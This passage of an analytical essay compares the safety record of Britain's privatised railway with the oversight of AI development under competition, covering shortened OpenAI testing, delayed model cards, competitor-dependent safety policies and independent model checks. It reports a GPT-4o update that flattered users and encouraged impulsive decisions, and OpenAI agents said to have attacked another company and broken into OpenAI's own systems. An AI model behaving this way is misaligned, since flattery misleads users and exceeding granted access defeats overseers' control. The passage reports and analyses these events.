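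The reply is also weakest for the kind of accident the race model describes. A company can't learn from complaints about a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and it can't pay for one that costs more than the company is worth. Markets are much better at punishing frequent small failures, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers, than rare large ones.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

The best-known claim that competition has reduced AI testing comes from an April 2025 report in the Financial Times. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, released in 2023, but gave testers only days to examine its new model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times's sources said the company wanted to keep up with rivals such as Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's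 *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The reduction in testing time is fairly well supported. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) records that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had done so in a relatively short time. But the comparison with GPT-4 is less fair than it looks, because GPT-4 was a large step up from earlier models, while by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models more often and could reuse tests. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated testing had made its evaluations more efficient.

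If OpenAI was right about that, the shorter period shows only that testing took less time. But the sources also said that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was giving it fewer resources, which would mean less oversight. Staff who ran the tests were in a good position to know, although their names and evidence are not public. None of the accounts identifies a dangerous fault in o3 that a longer test would have caught.

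More recent evidence suggests that OpenAI will now accept some delay and expense, at least for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. After further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had, so the model needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs.

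In November OpenAI also began to host outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement. Assessors already working inside the company should need less time to start testing a new model.

These measures don't establish how long a typical test now lasts, and OpenAI has published no figure directly comparable with the six months for GPT-4 or the few days for o3. Irregular's two or three days for a round of hacking tests show that some test periods were still short in 2026. But an engineer could have found the open internet connection in far less time than that, so lack of time doesn't explain that lapse in oversight.

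### Models that arrive before their paperwork

Developers usually describe a new model's safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. In early 2025 Google and OpenAI released several models without publishing this document first. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI gave subscribers to its most expensive plan a research agent, Deep Research, on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February, when it extended the service to more customers. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying that the model was not among the most advanced.

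A developer that publishes a document late may still have run the tests. Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and that the early version was experimental. A limited release can be a sensible precaution, since it exposes problems while fewer people are using the model.

The delay reduced oversight by people outside the company. For three weeks, businesses deciding whether to build Gemini 2.5 Pro into a product lacked Google's own account of the risks. An outside researcher who spotted a gap in the tests would have been too late to influence the release. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra before the model's release, which gave outsiders a better chance to object.

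### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the new version within days. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

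During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several measures. This update added a measure based on whether ChatGPT's users had given a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks that the new measure and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

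The completed update also had generally good scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A few of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody specifically reported sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style.

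Managers therefore had to weigh good figures against a vague unease, and they went by the figures. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version.

This case is better evidence of weak oversight than of speed pressure. People often cite it as an example of a company rushing a product out, but OpenAI mentions neither a deadline nor a competitor in its account. The people with the authority to stop the launch heard the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. Another month of the same tests might have produced the same good scores, because none of them measured the problem.

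Speed pressure may still have affected how managers treated the doubts. They asked whether a feeling justified holding back an update that had passed its tests, which put the burden of proof on the testers. If delay had had no drawbacks, they could have given the testers another week to find out what was bothering them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over poor behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said that personality and similar problems should be able to stop a launch, as other safety risks can.

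Speed also limited the harm. OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone in about a day, whereas Railtrack needed months to deal with its cracked rails. This is a reasonable argument for releasing software sooner and correcting it later, as long as the harm is noticeable and reversible. But a user who acted on the model's bad advice that weekend could not necessarily undo the result.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

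Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out when the company may build and release models capable of severe harm. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI writes that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

The clause requires OpenAI first to confirm that the risks have changed. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match whatever a rival does. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and under the same framework its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism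 when it appeared.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change. Two weeks later, it was still using the framework to classify Astra.

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost describes the change as weakening one of the company's cornerstone safety pledges.

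Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains commitments that Anthropic intends to apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

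Under these clauses, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic will accept stricter ones if its rivals behave well. Each company's caution therefore depends partly on how careful it believes the others are, much as in the race model.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

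The argument depends on whether the company making it is more careful than the ones that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will stop. The argument also leaves out what a pause might achieve besides slowing one company, such as persuading a government that the danger is real. Still, the old promise was less firm than it sounded, because earlier versions let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

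The new policy has a mixed effect on oversight. It requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and aims to have outside experts review the reports, so more people should be able to learn if a model is becoming dangerous. But it also removes a rule that would have obliged the company to stop. Anthropic's leaders can still halt a model, but they would now have to decide to do so while watching their rivals, and without a prior commitment that binds them.

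OpenAI says that it recently paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position, according to an AI-assisted summary of the company's statement, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company also argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and it wants its competitors to accept the same limits. A developer can evidently pause for a while despite competition, although OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another company and broken into OpenAI's own research systems.

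## Whether the divided railway was less safe

The crashes at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar show how safety work failed in particular places on the divided railway. But British Rail had serious crashes too, including the one at Clapham Junction, so these four can't establish whether rail travel became more dangerous overall. Finding out requires comparing the number of accidents after 1994 with the number British Rail would have had if the government had not divided it.

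In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Andrew Evans (2007) used British Rail's record to estimate how safe the railway would have been without privatisation. He found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe.

### British Rail's record as a yardstick

Evans, a professor of transport risk management at Imperial College London, collected data on almost all fatal railway accidents in Great Britain from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important train accidents in which nobody died. He sorted them into four types. The first is personal accidents, such as a train hitting a track worker or a passenger falling while boarding; he left out trespassers. The second is fatal collisions and derailments, including trains that overrun the end of the line. The third is fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles, mostly at level crossings. The fourth is "significant"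 train accidents, the non-fatal ones, which are mostly collisions and derailments.

Evans measured each type of accident against the distance trains travelled, since a busier railway will have more accidents even if each journey is as safe. Under British Rail all four rates had fallen. The rate of fatal collisions and derailments fell by about 5% a year, which halves it roughly every 14 years. Evans extended each trend beyond 1994 and multiplied it by the distance trains actually ran to estimate how many accidents to expect if the divided railway had improved as fast as British Rail.

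The table gives Evans's results as they appear in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which he also wrote. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated difference between actual and expected accidents.

| Type of accident | British Rail's yearly trend | Expected accidents | Actual accidents | Difference (standard error) | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
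|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal personal accidents | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) | 330 | 212 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) | 39.6 | 59 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) | 59.9 | 41 |
| Significant train accidents | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) | – | – |

The two middle rows cover the ten years from 1994 to 2003, and the others cover the nine years from April 1994. The divided railway had fewer accidents of every type than expected from British Rail's trend. It did worse only on the number of deaths in train collisions and derailments.

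### How much nine accidents can show

Most people who ask whether privatisation made the railway dangerous are thinking of fatal collisions and derailments, but there were very few of them. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every one. Besides the four well-known crashes, five smaller accidents between June 1994 and August 1996 killed ten people in total.

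Nine accidents is fewer than the 10.8 implied by British Rail's trend, but luck has a large effect on numbers this small. If accidents happen independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 4 to about 17 per decade, and the top of that range is nearly 60% above the trend. Even if the true average had been 15, about 7% of decades would have had nine accidents or fewer.

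The number of accidents expected from British Rail's trend is uncertain too. British Rail had 71 of these accidents in 27 years, too few to estimate the trend precisely, and the true improvement could have been anything from about 2% to 8% a year. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives a standard error of 3.0 for the nine actual accidents and 4.0 for the 10.8 expected ones. For independent errors, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

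Statisticians usually attribute a difference to chance unless it is at least twice its standard error, and −1.8 is far smaller than that. Within two standard errors either way, the divided railway could have had anywhere from about 12 fewer fatal accidents than British Rail's trend implied to about 8 more. Eight extra fatal accidents in ten years would be a serious deterioration, and the count is too imprecise to rule that out.

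### The larger counts

Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall in significant accidents. The divided railway had 231 fewer than expected, a gap of more than four standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 times. The range within two standard errors is 121 to 341 fewer accidents, a reduction of roughly 11% to 30%. The result for personal accidents is about as strong.

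These counts include a different mix of dangers. A derailment that hurts nobody may have little in common with a high-speed collision, so one type can become rarer while the other doesn't. The figures for significant accidents also include metros, such as the London Underground, which the government did not break up along with British Rail, so some of the improvement may have occurred there. The Independent also reported in 1999 that the HSE had recorded a 15% annual rise in significant accidents. Still, if dividing the railway had made its staff and managers generally more careless, this large count should have risen above the trend, but over the nine years it fell well below it.

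BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reported Evans's estimate that about 150 people were probably alive who would have died if the earlier trends had continued. The figures in the table, which stop in 2003, give about 118. Almost all of this reduction is in personal accidents, because the 19 extra deaths in train collisions and derailments cancel out the 19 fewer in collisions with road vehicles. The estimate is therefore little reassurance about crashes like Hatfield. It is more relevant to the treatment of contractors' staff, since personal accidents include track workers hit by trains.

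### The deaths at Ladbroke Grove

Evans calculated the 39.6 expected deaths by multiplying the 10.8 expected accidents by British Rail's average of 3.7 deaths per accident. The actual number was 19.4 higher, but the standard error was 28.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The standard error is so large because a few crashes cause most of the deaths. Of the 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019, 54 killed one or two people and only three killed more than 30: Hither Green in 1967, Clapham Junction in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove. On the divided railway, six fatal accidents killed 17 people from 1994 to 1998, and three killed 42 from 1999 to 2003.

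One way to check the effect of these rare disasters is to exclude them from both periods. Based on British Rail's record without Hither Green and Clapham Junction, about 27 deaths would be expected on the divided railway. The actual number, excluding Ladbroke Grove, was 28.

Evans sees no reason to blame privatisation for the severity of the Ladbroke Grove crash, because British Rail would have been running the same types of train. This argument concerns only the number of deaths, and he accepts that British Rail might well have avoided the particular crashes at Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield.

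### Objections to the yardstick

Christian Wolmar, a railway journalist whose book *Broken Rails* (2001) blames privatisation for those two crashes, told the BBC that nobody can prove British Rail's improvement would have continued at the same pace. Better technology and public demand for safety might have sped it up. This objection is fair, but only a large change would reverse the result for significant accidents. To match the divided railway's total of 915, British Rail would have had to cut its accident rate by roughly 9% a year from 1994, about twice its earlier pace. For fatal collisions and derailments, a much smaller improvement would have been enough.

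Evans replies that people know about the crashes that happened after privatisation but not about any it prevented. Detailed accounts of crashes will therefore tend to make any change look harmful. This is a good reason not to estimate the overall danger from four investigations, but it doesn't undermine their findings about why each crash happened.

The new companies also inherited British Rail's trains, signals, rules and many of its staff. A railway can rely on these for years, and the measure counts in the new owners' favour any improvement that was already under way.

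New equipment is another possible explanation, but it can't explain much of the result. The Train Protection and Warning System brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Before it was installed, Britain had about four fatal accidents a decade in which drivers passed red signals, and Evans credits the system for there having been none since Ladbroke Grove. But it came late in the period and probably prevented about one accident at most. Four of the nine accidents between 1994 and 2003 were of this kind, which is the usual number.

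The Railway Inspectorate grew from 31 staff at the end of 1988 to 71 in March 1994 and 186 in March 2002. Some of the increase was a response to accidents under British Rail, but Evans thinks restructuring caused most of it, because a divided industry has more companies and documents to check. The divided railway in his comparison therefore had several times as many inspectors. Accident figures can't show whether division did no harm or the extra inspection made up for the harm it did.

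The months after Hatfield, when Railtrack slowed trains across the country, also count in the divided railway's favour. If the speed restrictions prevented a second derailment, they improved the accident figures, but Railtrack imposed them in an emergency that its own ignorance had made worse.

### Evidence from other industries and countries

Several wider reviews reached similar conclusions. Elvik's *Economic deregulation and transport safety* (2006) combined 25 studies, mostly of roads and aviation. It found that deregulation had no significant effect on road safety and no apparent effect on air safety. The only two railway studies associated deregulation with better safety, but Elvik warned that deregulation might not be the cause.

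Egan, Petticrew and colleagues (2007), in *Profits before people*, searched for studies of how privatisation had affected health and safety in any industry in any OECD country since 1945. From more than 13,000 titles, they found 11 usable studies. None gave robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries, although the most reliable one found more stress-related illness among staff after a privatisation that cut jobs. They concluded that the public debate rested on very little evidence.

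Both reviews used an early version of Evans's study as their only evidence on Britain's railway, and Evans wrote the OECD's report. All three therefore depend on the same analysis of the divided railway's safety.

The OECD's report also contains Evans's study of Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. He again extended the trend from before privatisation and found 331 train accidents over the next 20 years, compared with the 452 expected. The gap is 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. He counted accidents rather than deaths, so the 2005 Amagasaki derailment, which killed 107 people, counts as one of the 331.

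In the United States, railways were already private, and between 1976 and 1980 the government gave them more freedom over prices and routes. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, found that safety worsened before this reform, not after it. From the mid-1960s, railways that were short of money neglected their track while running heavier wagons, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. After the reform they invested more, and by the early 2000s the rate of accidents caused by track defects was a quarter of its 1978 peak. But federal inspections increased at about the same time, so Savage could not say how much each contributed. Railways had also cut back on shunting wagons in yards, where most derailments happened.

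Savage points out that American railways own their track and run trains on it, and Japan's new passenger companies mostly did the same. Their records provide evidence about private ownership and commercial freedom, but very little about separating track from trains, as Britain did.

Beck and Watterson (2022), in *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters*, disagree with the reviews. They counted technological disasters that killed at least ten people in Britain, across all industries. There were 27 between 1979 and 1997, when Conservative governments were privatising state industries, and four between 1998 and 2007. They concluded that privatisation had led to more disasters and more deaths.

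The comparison is a poor test of the divided railway, because the railway was divided for only the last few years of the earlier period. The Ladbroke Grove crash happened in the later period, which was apparently safer. The yearly number of disasters in the privatisation years was not significantly higher than in 1970–1978. Beck and Watterson found stronger results for deaths, but their test treats each death as a separate event, even though one sinking ship can kill nearly 200 people. This makes chance differences look much more significant than they are.

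### Broken rails before Hatfield

Savage's account of neglected track suggests that accident statistics have another weakness, because a railway can neglect its rails for years before anyone dies. The number of rails that break each year should give an earlier warning. Ministers gave Parliament the following figures for Railtrack's network, which are in the official record, Hansard (2001), with a revision to the final year's figure in Hansard (2002).

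| Year (April to March) | Broken rails |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 752 |
| 1996–97 | 709 |
| 1997–98 | 755 |
| 1998–99 | 952 |
| 1999–2000 | 919 |
| 2000–01 | 697 |

The number barely changed for three years, then rose by 26% in a single year. The Hatfield crash happened halfway through 2000–01, and the lower figure for that year includes several months when Railtrack was slowing trains and replacing rails.

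Heavier use explains some of the rise in rail breaks. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000) recorded that passenger traffic had grown by 27% and freight by 35% since 1995–96. But breaks rose by a quarter in a single year, and traffic didn't grow that fast. Railway Gazette also reported a rise in breaks per million train-miles, a measure that should allow for extra trains. That rate had been rising since 1989, five years before the split, and climbed rapidly in 1998–99. On the main line between London and Rugby, Railway Gazette reported 53 breaks in five months of a mild winter, compared with 12 a year earlier.

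*The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation*, a presentation on the British government's website, quotes Railtrack's head of track, David Ventry, who in 1999 blamed much of the rise on poor maintenance rather than traffic. He found "widespread noncompliance" with track standards and thought the balance between commercial pressures and safety was "overwhelmingly towards the commercial". He had little reason to exaggerate his own employer's failings, so his account is good evidence that the track was getting worse.

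It is less clear that dividing the railway was the cause. The Spectator's *The Politics of Fear*, an opinion piece that defends privatisation, blames Railtrack's engineers for deciding to stop grinding the rails in 1995, while the state still owned the company. Grinding is a routine treatment that removes a thin layer of steel before small cracks can grow. Railtrack had resumed it by 1999. If this is right, the decision took about three years to increase the number of broken rails and five to cause a death. But Railtrack was already separate from train operations in 1995, so the decision is evidence against blaming private ownership but not fragmentation.

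Broken rails rarely kill people. Most signalling systems pass an electric current through the rails to detect trains, and a break usually interrupts the current and turns the signal red. According to Railway Gazette, derailments caused by broken rails killed only two people between the Hither Green derailment in 1967 and Hatfield. More than 4,000 rails broke on Railtrack's network in the five years to March 2000 without causing a fatal derailment. Track could therefore deteriorate badly with almost no effect on Evans's figures.

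His study includes Hatfield and Potters Bar, so it would have captured some delayed damage. If much more damage had been building up, crashes should have followed after 2003, but there was only one fatal train collision or derailment between then and the end of 2019. However, Network Rail had already replaced Railtrack by 2003.

### Accident figures and the quality of oversight

Lord Cullen accepted in 2001 that the long-term accident trend was favourable, but found that the industry did not have adequate control of its contractors. These findings are consistent because the accident trend measures how often people were harmed, while the audits of contractors, which recorded compliance of roughly 60%, measured how often people followed the procedures meant to prevent harm.

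A railway has several precautions against most dangers. If a contractor leaves a cracked rail in place, an inspector may find it, the signalling may detect the break, or the next train may be going slowly enough to stay upright. Maintenance can deteriorate for years while the other precautions keep passengers alive, but it then takes fewer further mistakes to cause a crash.

The number of crashes may not show even a large increase in one kind of risk. Only two of the nine fatal accidents, Hatfield and Potters Bar, came from badly maintained track. Suppose that British Rail would have averaged one such accident a decade, and that poor control of contractors doubled the risk. Even without that increase, about a quarter of decades would have two or more such accidents, so nobody could tell from two crashes that the risk had doubled.

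The broken rails are a better test of oversight than the number of crashes, because the regulators knew about them well before Hatfield. In August 1999 Tom Winsor, the Rail Regulator, told Railtrack that the rise in broken rails was "clear evidence of failing asset management". According to Hansard (1999), the railway inspectorate ordered Railtrack to produce an urgent plan for better maintenance and inspection. In a good example of oversight working, the inspectorate had also banned trains from the Severn Tunnel until Railtrack carried out repairs.

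The inspectorate served Railtrack with 18 enforcement notices in 1999–2000, up from eight the year before (Hansard, 2000). Such figures are hard to interpret, because inspectors may issue more notices when the track gets worse or when they look harder. Similarly, Elvik, quoted by the OECD, says that a large number of reports of minor incidents can be a sign that people take safety seriously.

The regulators were much slower to change the way Railtrack managed its rails. The Independent reported that Winsor ordered an independent investigation by American consultants on 4 August 2000, a year after his first warning. Their report came out on 9 November, 23 days after the Hatfield crash.

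## The argument from the railway to AI, premise by premise

Railtrack's regulators knew that more rails were breaking, but they did not get the track repaired in time. It is tempting to expect the same of AI simply because that industry also has many companies in a hurry. Behind this comparison is a longer argument:

1. Dividing safety-critical work creates interfaces and scatters the knowledge needed to manage them.
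2. Under speed pressure, organisations neglect work at the interfaces that nobody pays them to do.
3. Neglected interfaces weaken oversight.
4. Companies divide and hurry AI work in the same way.
5. Therefore the oversight of AI will predictably weaken.

The conclusion is about oversight, so it could be true even though Evans found no evidence that the divided railway had more accidents. But given that finding, nobody can prove the argument by pointing to the crashes.

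### Outsourced aircraft maintenance

In his report for the OECD, Evans himself listed ways restructuring could make a railway less safe. The companies might define their new responsibilities badly, and safety-critical information might get lost between companies. Both happened on the British railway, which supports the first premise.

Aviation is the obvious counterexample. Separate companies build, fly and repair aircraft, yet flying is very safe. Maintenance is the part of aviation most like Railtrack's business, because airlines pay other firms to do work on which passengers' lives depend. Outside firms did 37% of US airlines' maintenance in 1996 and 64% a little over a decade later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Outsourced repair for planes*. The share then stayed about the same. 28 airlines spent between 58% and 64% of their maintenance budgets on outside firms each year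 from 2010 to 2014, according to *Aviation Safety* (2016), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Airlines generally do most of the light overnight work themselves and send out some or all of the heavier jobs.

Airlines do not appear to have become less safe as they outsourced more maintenance, which suggests that dividing this work is not dangerous in itself. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2012 that detailed statistical analysis showed no measurable harm to safety. *Airline Maintenance Outsource Strategy and Aviation Safety*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, compared how much major US airlines outsourced with their accident and incident rates from 1995 to 2019, and also found no effect. Airlines in better financial health had better safety records, so an airline's finances may matter more than who repairs its planes.

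The contractors work under rules that address several of Railtrack's problems. An airline remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, whoever repairs them, and must ensure that contractors follow its requirements. Contractors also need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA oversees more than 5,000 repair stations, according to AIN's *Latest DOT IG Audit Underway of FAA Repair Station Oversight* (2026). Some stations received about 50 visits a year just from the FAA offices that supervise airlines. GAO treated this as a sign of poor coordination, but it also means that those stations were inspected often. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, said it had seen no evidence that foreign repair stations did less safe work, "provided the repair stations and personnel are properly certificated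 and regulated".

In 1996, an airline's poor supervision of its contractor contributed to a crash that killed all 110 people on board. The trade article *It's Safe ... Really* recounts that ValuJet Flight 592, which caught fire and crashed in Florida, was carrying oxygen generators from the airline's maintenance contractor, SabreTech. They were badly packed and wrongly labelled, and some had no safety caps. Federal investigators blamed both SabreTech and ValuJet, which had failed to oversee SabreTech properly.

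The FAA doesn't always meet these conditions either. In 2007 DOT OIG, the US transport department's inspector general, told Congress that the FAA needed to be vigilant in finding and monitoring the most critical outsourced work. In 2016 GAO found that the FAA still did not record how much work each repair station did for US airlines and had no way to measure whether its new oversight system worked. Yamat (2026) reported that another inspector general audit had found the FAA had too few staff to monitor United Airlines' maintenance effectively and had sometimes inspected it by video when it should have visited.

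Repair stations abroad are the most disputed part of the system. *A literary survey on the U.S. airline maintenance outsourcing* (Jin and Lu, 2023) accuses the journalist James Steele of fearmongering for writing that foreign mechanics lack FAA certificates and that their employers get less scrutiny. GAO's findings partly support Steele, because the FAA had different rules for foreign stations and difficulty inspecting them unannounced. *Supply chains, maintenance and safety in the Australian airline industry* (Gregson, Hampson and colleagues) argues more generally that longer supply chains make thorough oversight more complicated and expensive.

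Aviation is strong evidence that an industry can divide safety-critical work for decades and remain very safe, although the absence of crashes doesn't prove that its oversight is good, any more than it did on the railway. The first premise remains true, since the division of work is the reason airlines and the FAA put so much effort into inspection. But the premise establishes only that division makes oversight harder and more expensive, and an industry can choose to pay for that oversight.

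### Work that is nobody's job

The second premise is that interfaces suffer when there is speed pressure and nobody pays for the work. Southall supports the part about payment, since the companies had no agreed way to share the costs of Automatic Train Protection. Smith's doctoral thesis, *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000* (2002), supports the part about pressure. Drawing on documents and interviews, Smith argues that the Rail Regulator and the franchising office worked against safety by threatening companies with severe financial penalties for missing their performance targets. But Lord Cullen, who heard much of the same evidence, had no specific example of anyone putting performance ahead of safety.

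People also neglect interfaces for reasons unrelated to separate payments. British Rail was a single organisation, yet after the Clapham crash Hidden had to recommend that it put one clearly identified person in overall charge of every new project.

Lack of payment is therefore only one reason why nobody may be responsible for work at an interface. A job description may be vague, a post may be vacant, or each team may think that another has done the work. Speed pressure probably makes all of these problems worse, because looking for unassigned work takes time and a manager can skip it without missing a deadline, but the railway evidence doesn't measure this effect. Airlines also lose money whenever a plane is in the hangar, yet they have mostly kept their maintenance safe. A more defensible premise would be that organisations tend to neglect an interface unless somebody is responsible for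 it, and that time pressure makes this neglect more likely.

### When more companies mean more checks

The third premise is almost true by definition. If safety depends on how two companies' work fits together and nobody is watching the combination, nobody can learn of a danger there and stop it. The best objection is that in a divided industry another company may notice the danger. First Great Western, for example, had a strong reason to complain about signal SN109, because its own trains were at risk and the signal belonged to Railtrack. A manager at British Rail might have been more reluctant to criticise a colleague's signal. Similarly, an external evaluator of AI models has less reason than the developer to overlook a fault that would delay a launch.

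A second check can greatly reduce the number of missed faults if it is independent of the first. Suppose a developer's tests miss 20% of a model's faults and an outside evaluator's tests also miss 20%. If the two are independent, the evaluator will miss 20% of the faults that got past the developer, so together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A third independent check with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.8%.

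The benefit mostly disappears if both checks have the same blind spots. Suppose they use the same test questions, and 15% of faults cannot be detected with any of them. Each check misses 20% of all faults, so it misses that 15% plus another 5%, which is about 5.9% of the detectable faults. If these other misses are independent, the two checks together miss 15% + 85% × 0.059², or about 15.3%. Adding more checks that use the same questions can never bring the figure below 15%. If both checks missed exactly the same faults, together they would still miss 20%, and the second would catch nothing the first had missed.

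Shared blind spots are a serious possibility in AI, because so many companies depend on the same few suppliers. Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in the AI supply chain, but warned that when a small number of them control a resource, a local problem can spread through the whole system. In the incidents involving Irregular, for example, four competing developers had bought tests from the same supplier. Two evaluators may also use the same language model to grade their results, in which case they will tend to miss the same problems.

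Checks can also weaken one another. If the developer and the evaluator each relax because they know about the other, and each misses 45% of faults, together they miss about 20%, which is no better than one careful check. In the experiment with teams of AI agents, a group of agents that could each have checked did worse than one agent working alone.

All these figures concern finding faults, which someone must then fix. First Great Western's complaint about signal SN109 identified a fault, but Railtrack did not change the signal. The third premise is therefore strongest where the checks share a supplier or the checker has no power over the work. An independent company that can refuse the product is a safeguard, and division may improve oversight if it creates one.

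### How AI differs from the railway

The fourth premise depends on the words "in the same way". The government split up a working railway. British Rail had shared experts, common rules and engineers who knew one another, and investigators could say what the split had removed. AI companies have never worked under a single authority, so there was no earlier unified system from which oversight could "weaken". The conclusion makes more sense if it means that oversight gets worse as the supply chain grows longer and more competitive, or that it is worse than it would be if one organisation controlled the work.

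Kemp observes that companies starting a completely new and potentially hazardous enterprise normally assess the risks in detail, while an old industry tends to assume that its system is basically safe and checks only whether each small change makes known risks worse. AI is a new industry, so its companies have less excuse for that assumption. But the divided railway still had British Rail's rules, signals and trained staff. A company adding a chatbot to its website has no equivalent, so if it neglects the interface with its supplier, its customers may have no other protection.

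The most advanced AI work is also less divided than the railway was. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI is at once a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. The same is broadly true of other leading developers, which train, test and sell their own models and so rarely need another company's agreement to hold back a dangerous one. Warnings can still get lost between their teams, as they did at OpenAI in 2026, but large organisations generally have this problem. The railway argument applies much better to deployers that build products on models they didn't train and can't inspect.

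The argument is therefore strongest where a single failure is likely to do less damage. A bad combination of instructions and model, for example, might harm some customers of one electricity supplier. But if a model becomes capable of catastrophic harm, the developer that trained it will make most of the important decisions. That integration creates a different weakness, because the company that judges whether the model is safe also wants to sell it.

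Models also change much faster than railways. A rail can stay in place for decades, while a developer may release a new version of a model within weeks. This makes some mistakes easier to correct, as when OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But knowledge also goes out of date faster. An engineer who learned in 1995 that a curve was prone to cracking still knew something useful in 2000. A deployer that spends a month finding a model's weaknesses may have to start again when the next version arrives, and its suppliers may also have changed their filters and tools. On balance, this probably strengthens the argument, because the developer and deployer have to work out the interface between them again with each release.

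Finally, AI has no long accident record. Evans had 27 years of British Rail's accidents and still could not estimate the trend in fatal crashes precisely. Nobody has a comparable series for AI, with consistent definitions and a measure of use from which to calculate an accident rate. If AI incidents doubled next year, the cause might be worse oversight, wider use or better reporting.

The OECD report describes a possible alternative, collecting "leading indicators" that give warning before an accident, such as near misses, audits and inspections of whether safety measures are present and working. For AI this could mean recording how often someone confirms that a test environment is closed before a test begins. Evans relied only on accidents, because counts of minor incidents can reflect changes in reporting, but anyone who did the same for AI would have very little to count.

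### The warning of 1993

The word "predictably" adds the claim that people can foresee the weakening. On the railway, the Health and Safety Commission, which supervised the HSE, did foresee it. In July 1992 ministers said they were asking the Commission to arrange a study of what privatisation would mean for safety (Hansard, 1992). The Commission gave its warning in a report early in 1993, and in August its chairman, Sir John Cullen (not the judge who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry), repeated it to a seminar of potential rail contractors.

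In *Rail sell-off 'could increase accidents'*, Clement (1993) reports Sir John as saying that companies with little or no experience of running railways might enter the industry, with staff who knew little about railway safety. Without adequate controls, accidents would probably become more frequent and possibly more severe. Outside operators therefore had to show that they could identify risks, establish chains of responsibility, cooperate with other companies and keep their staff competent.

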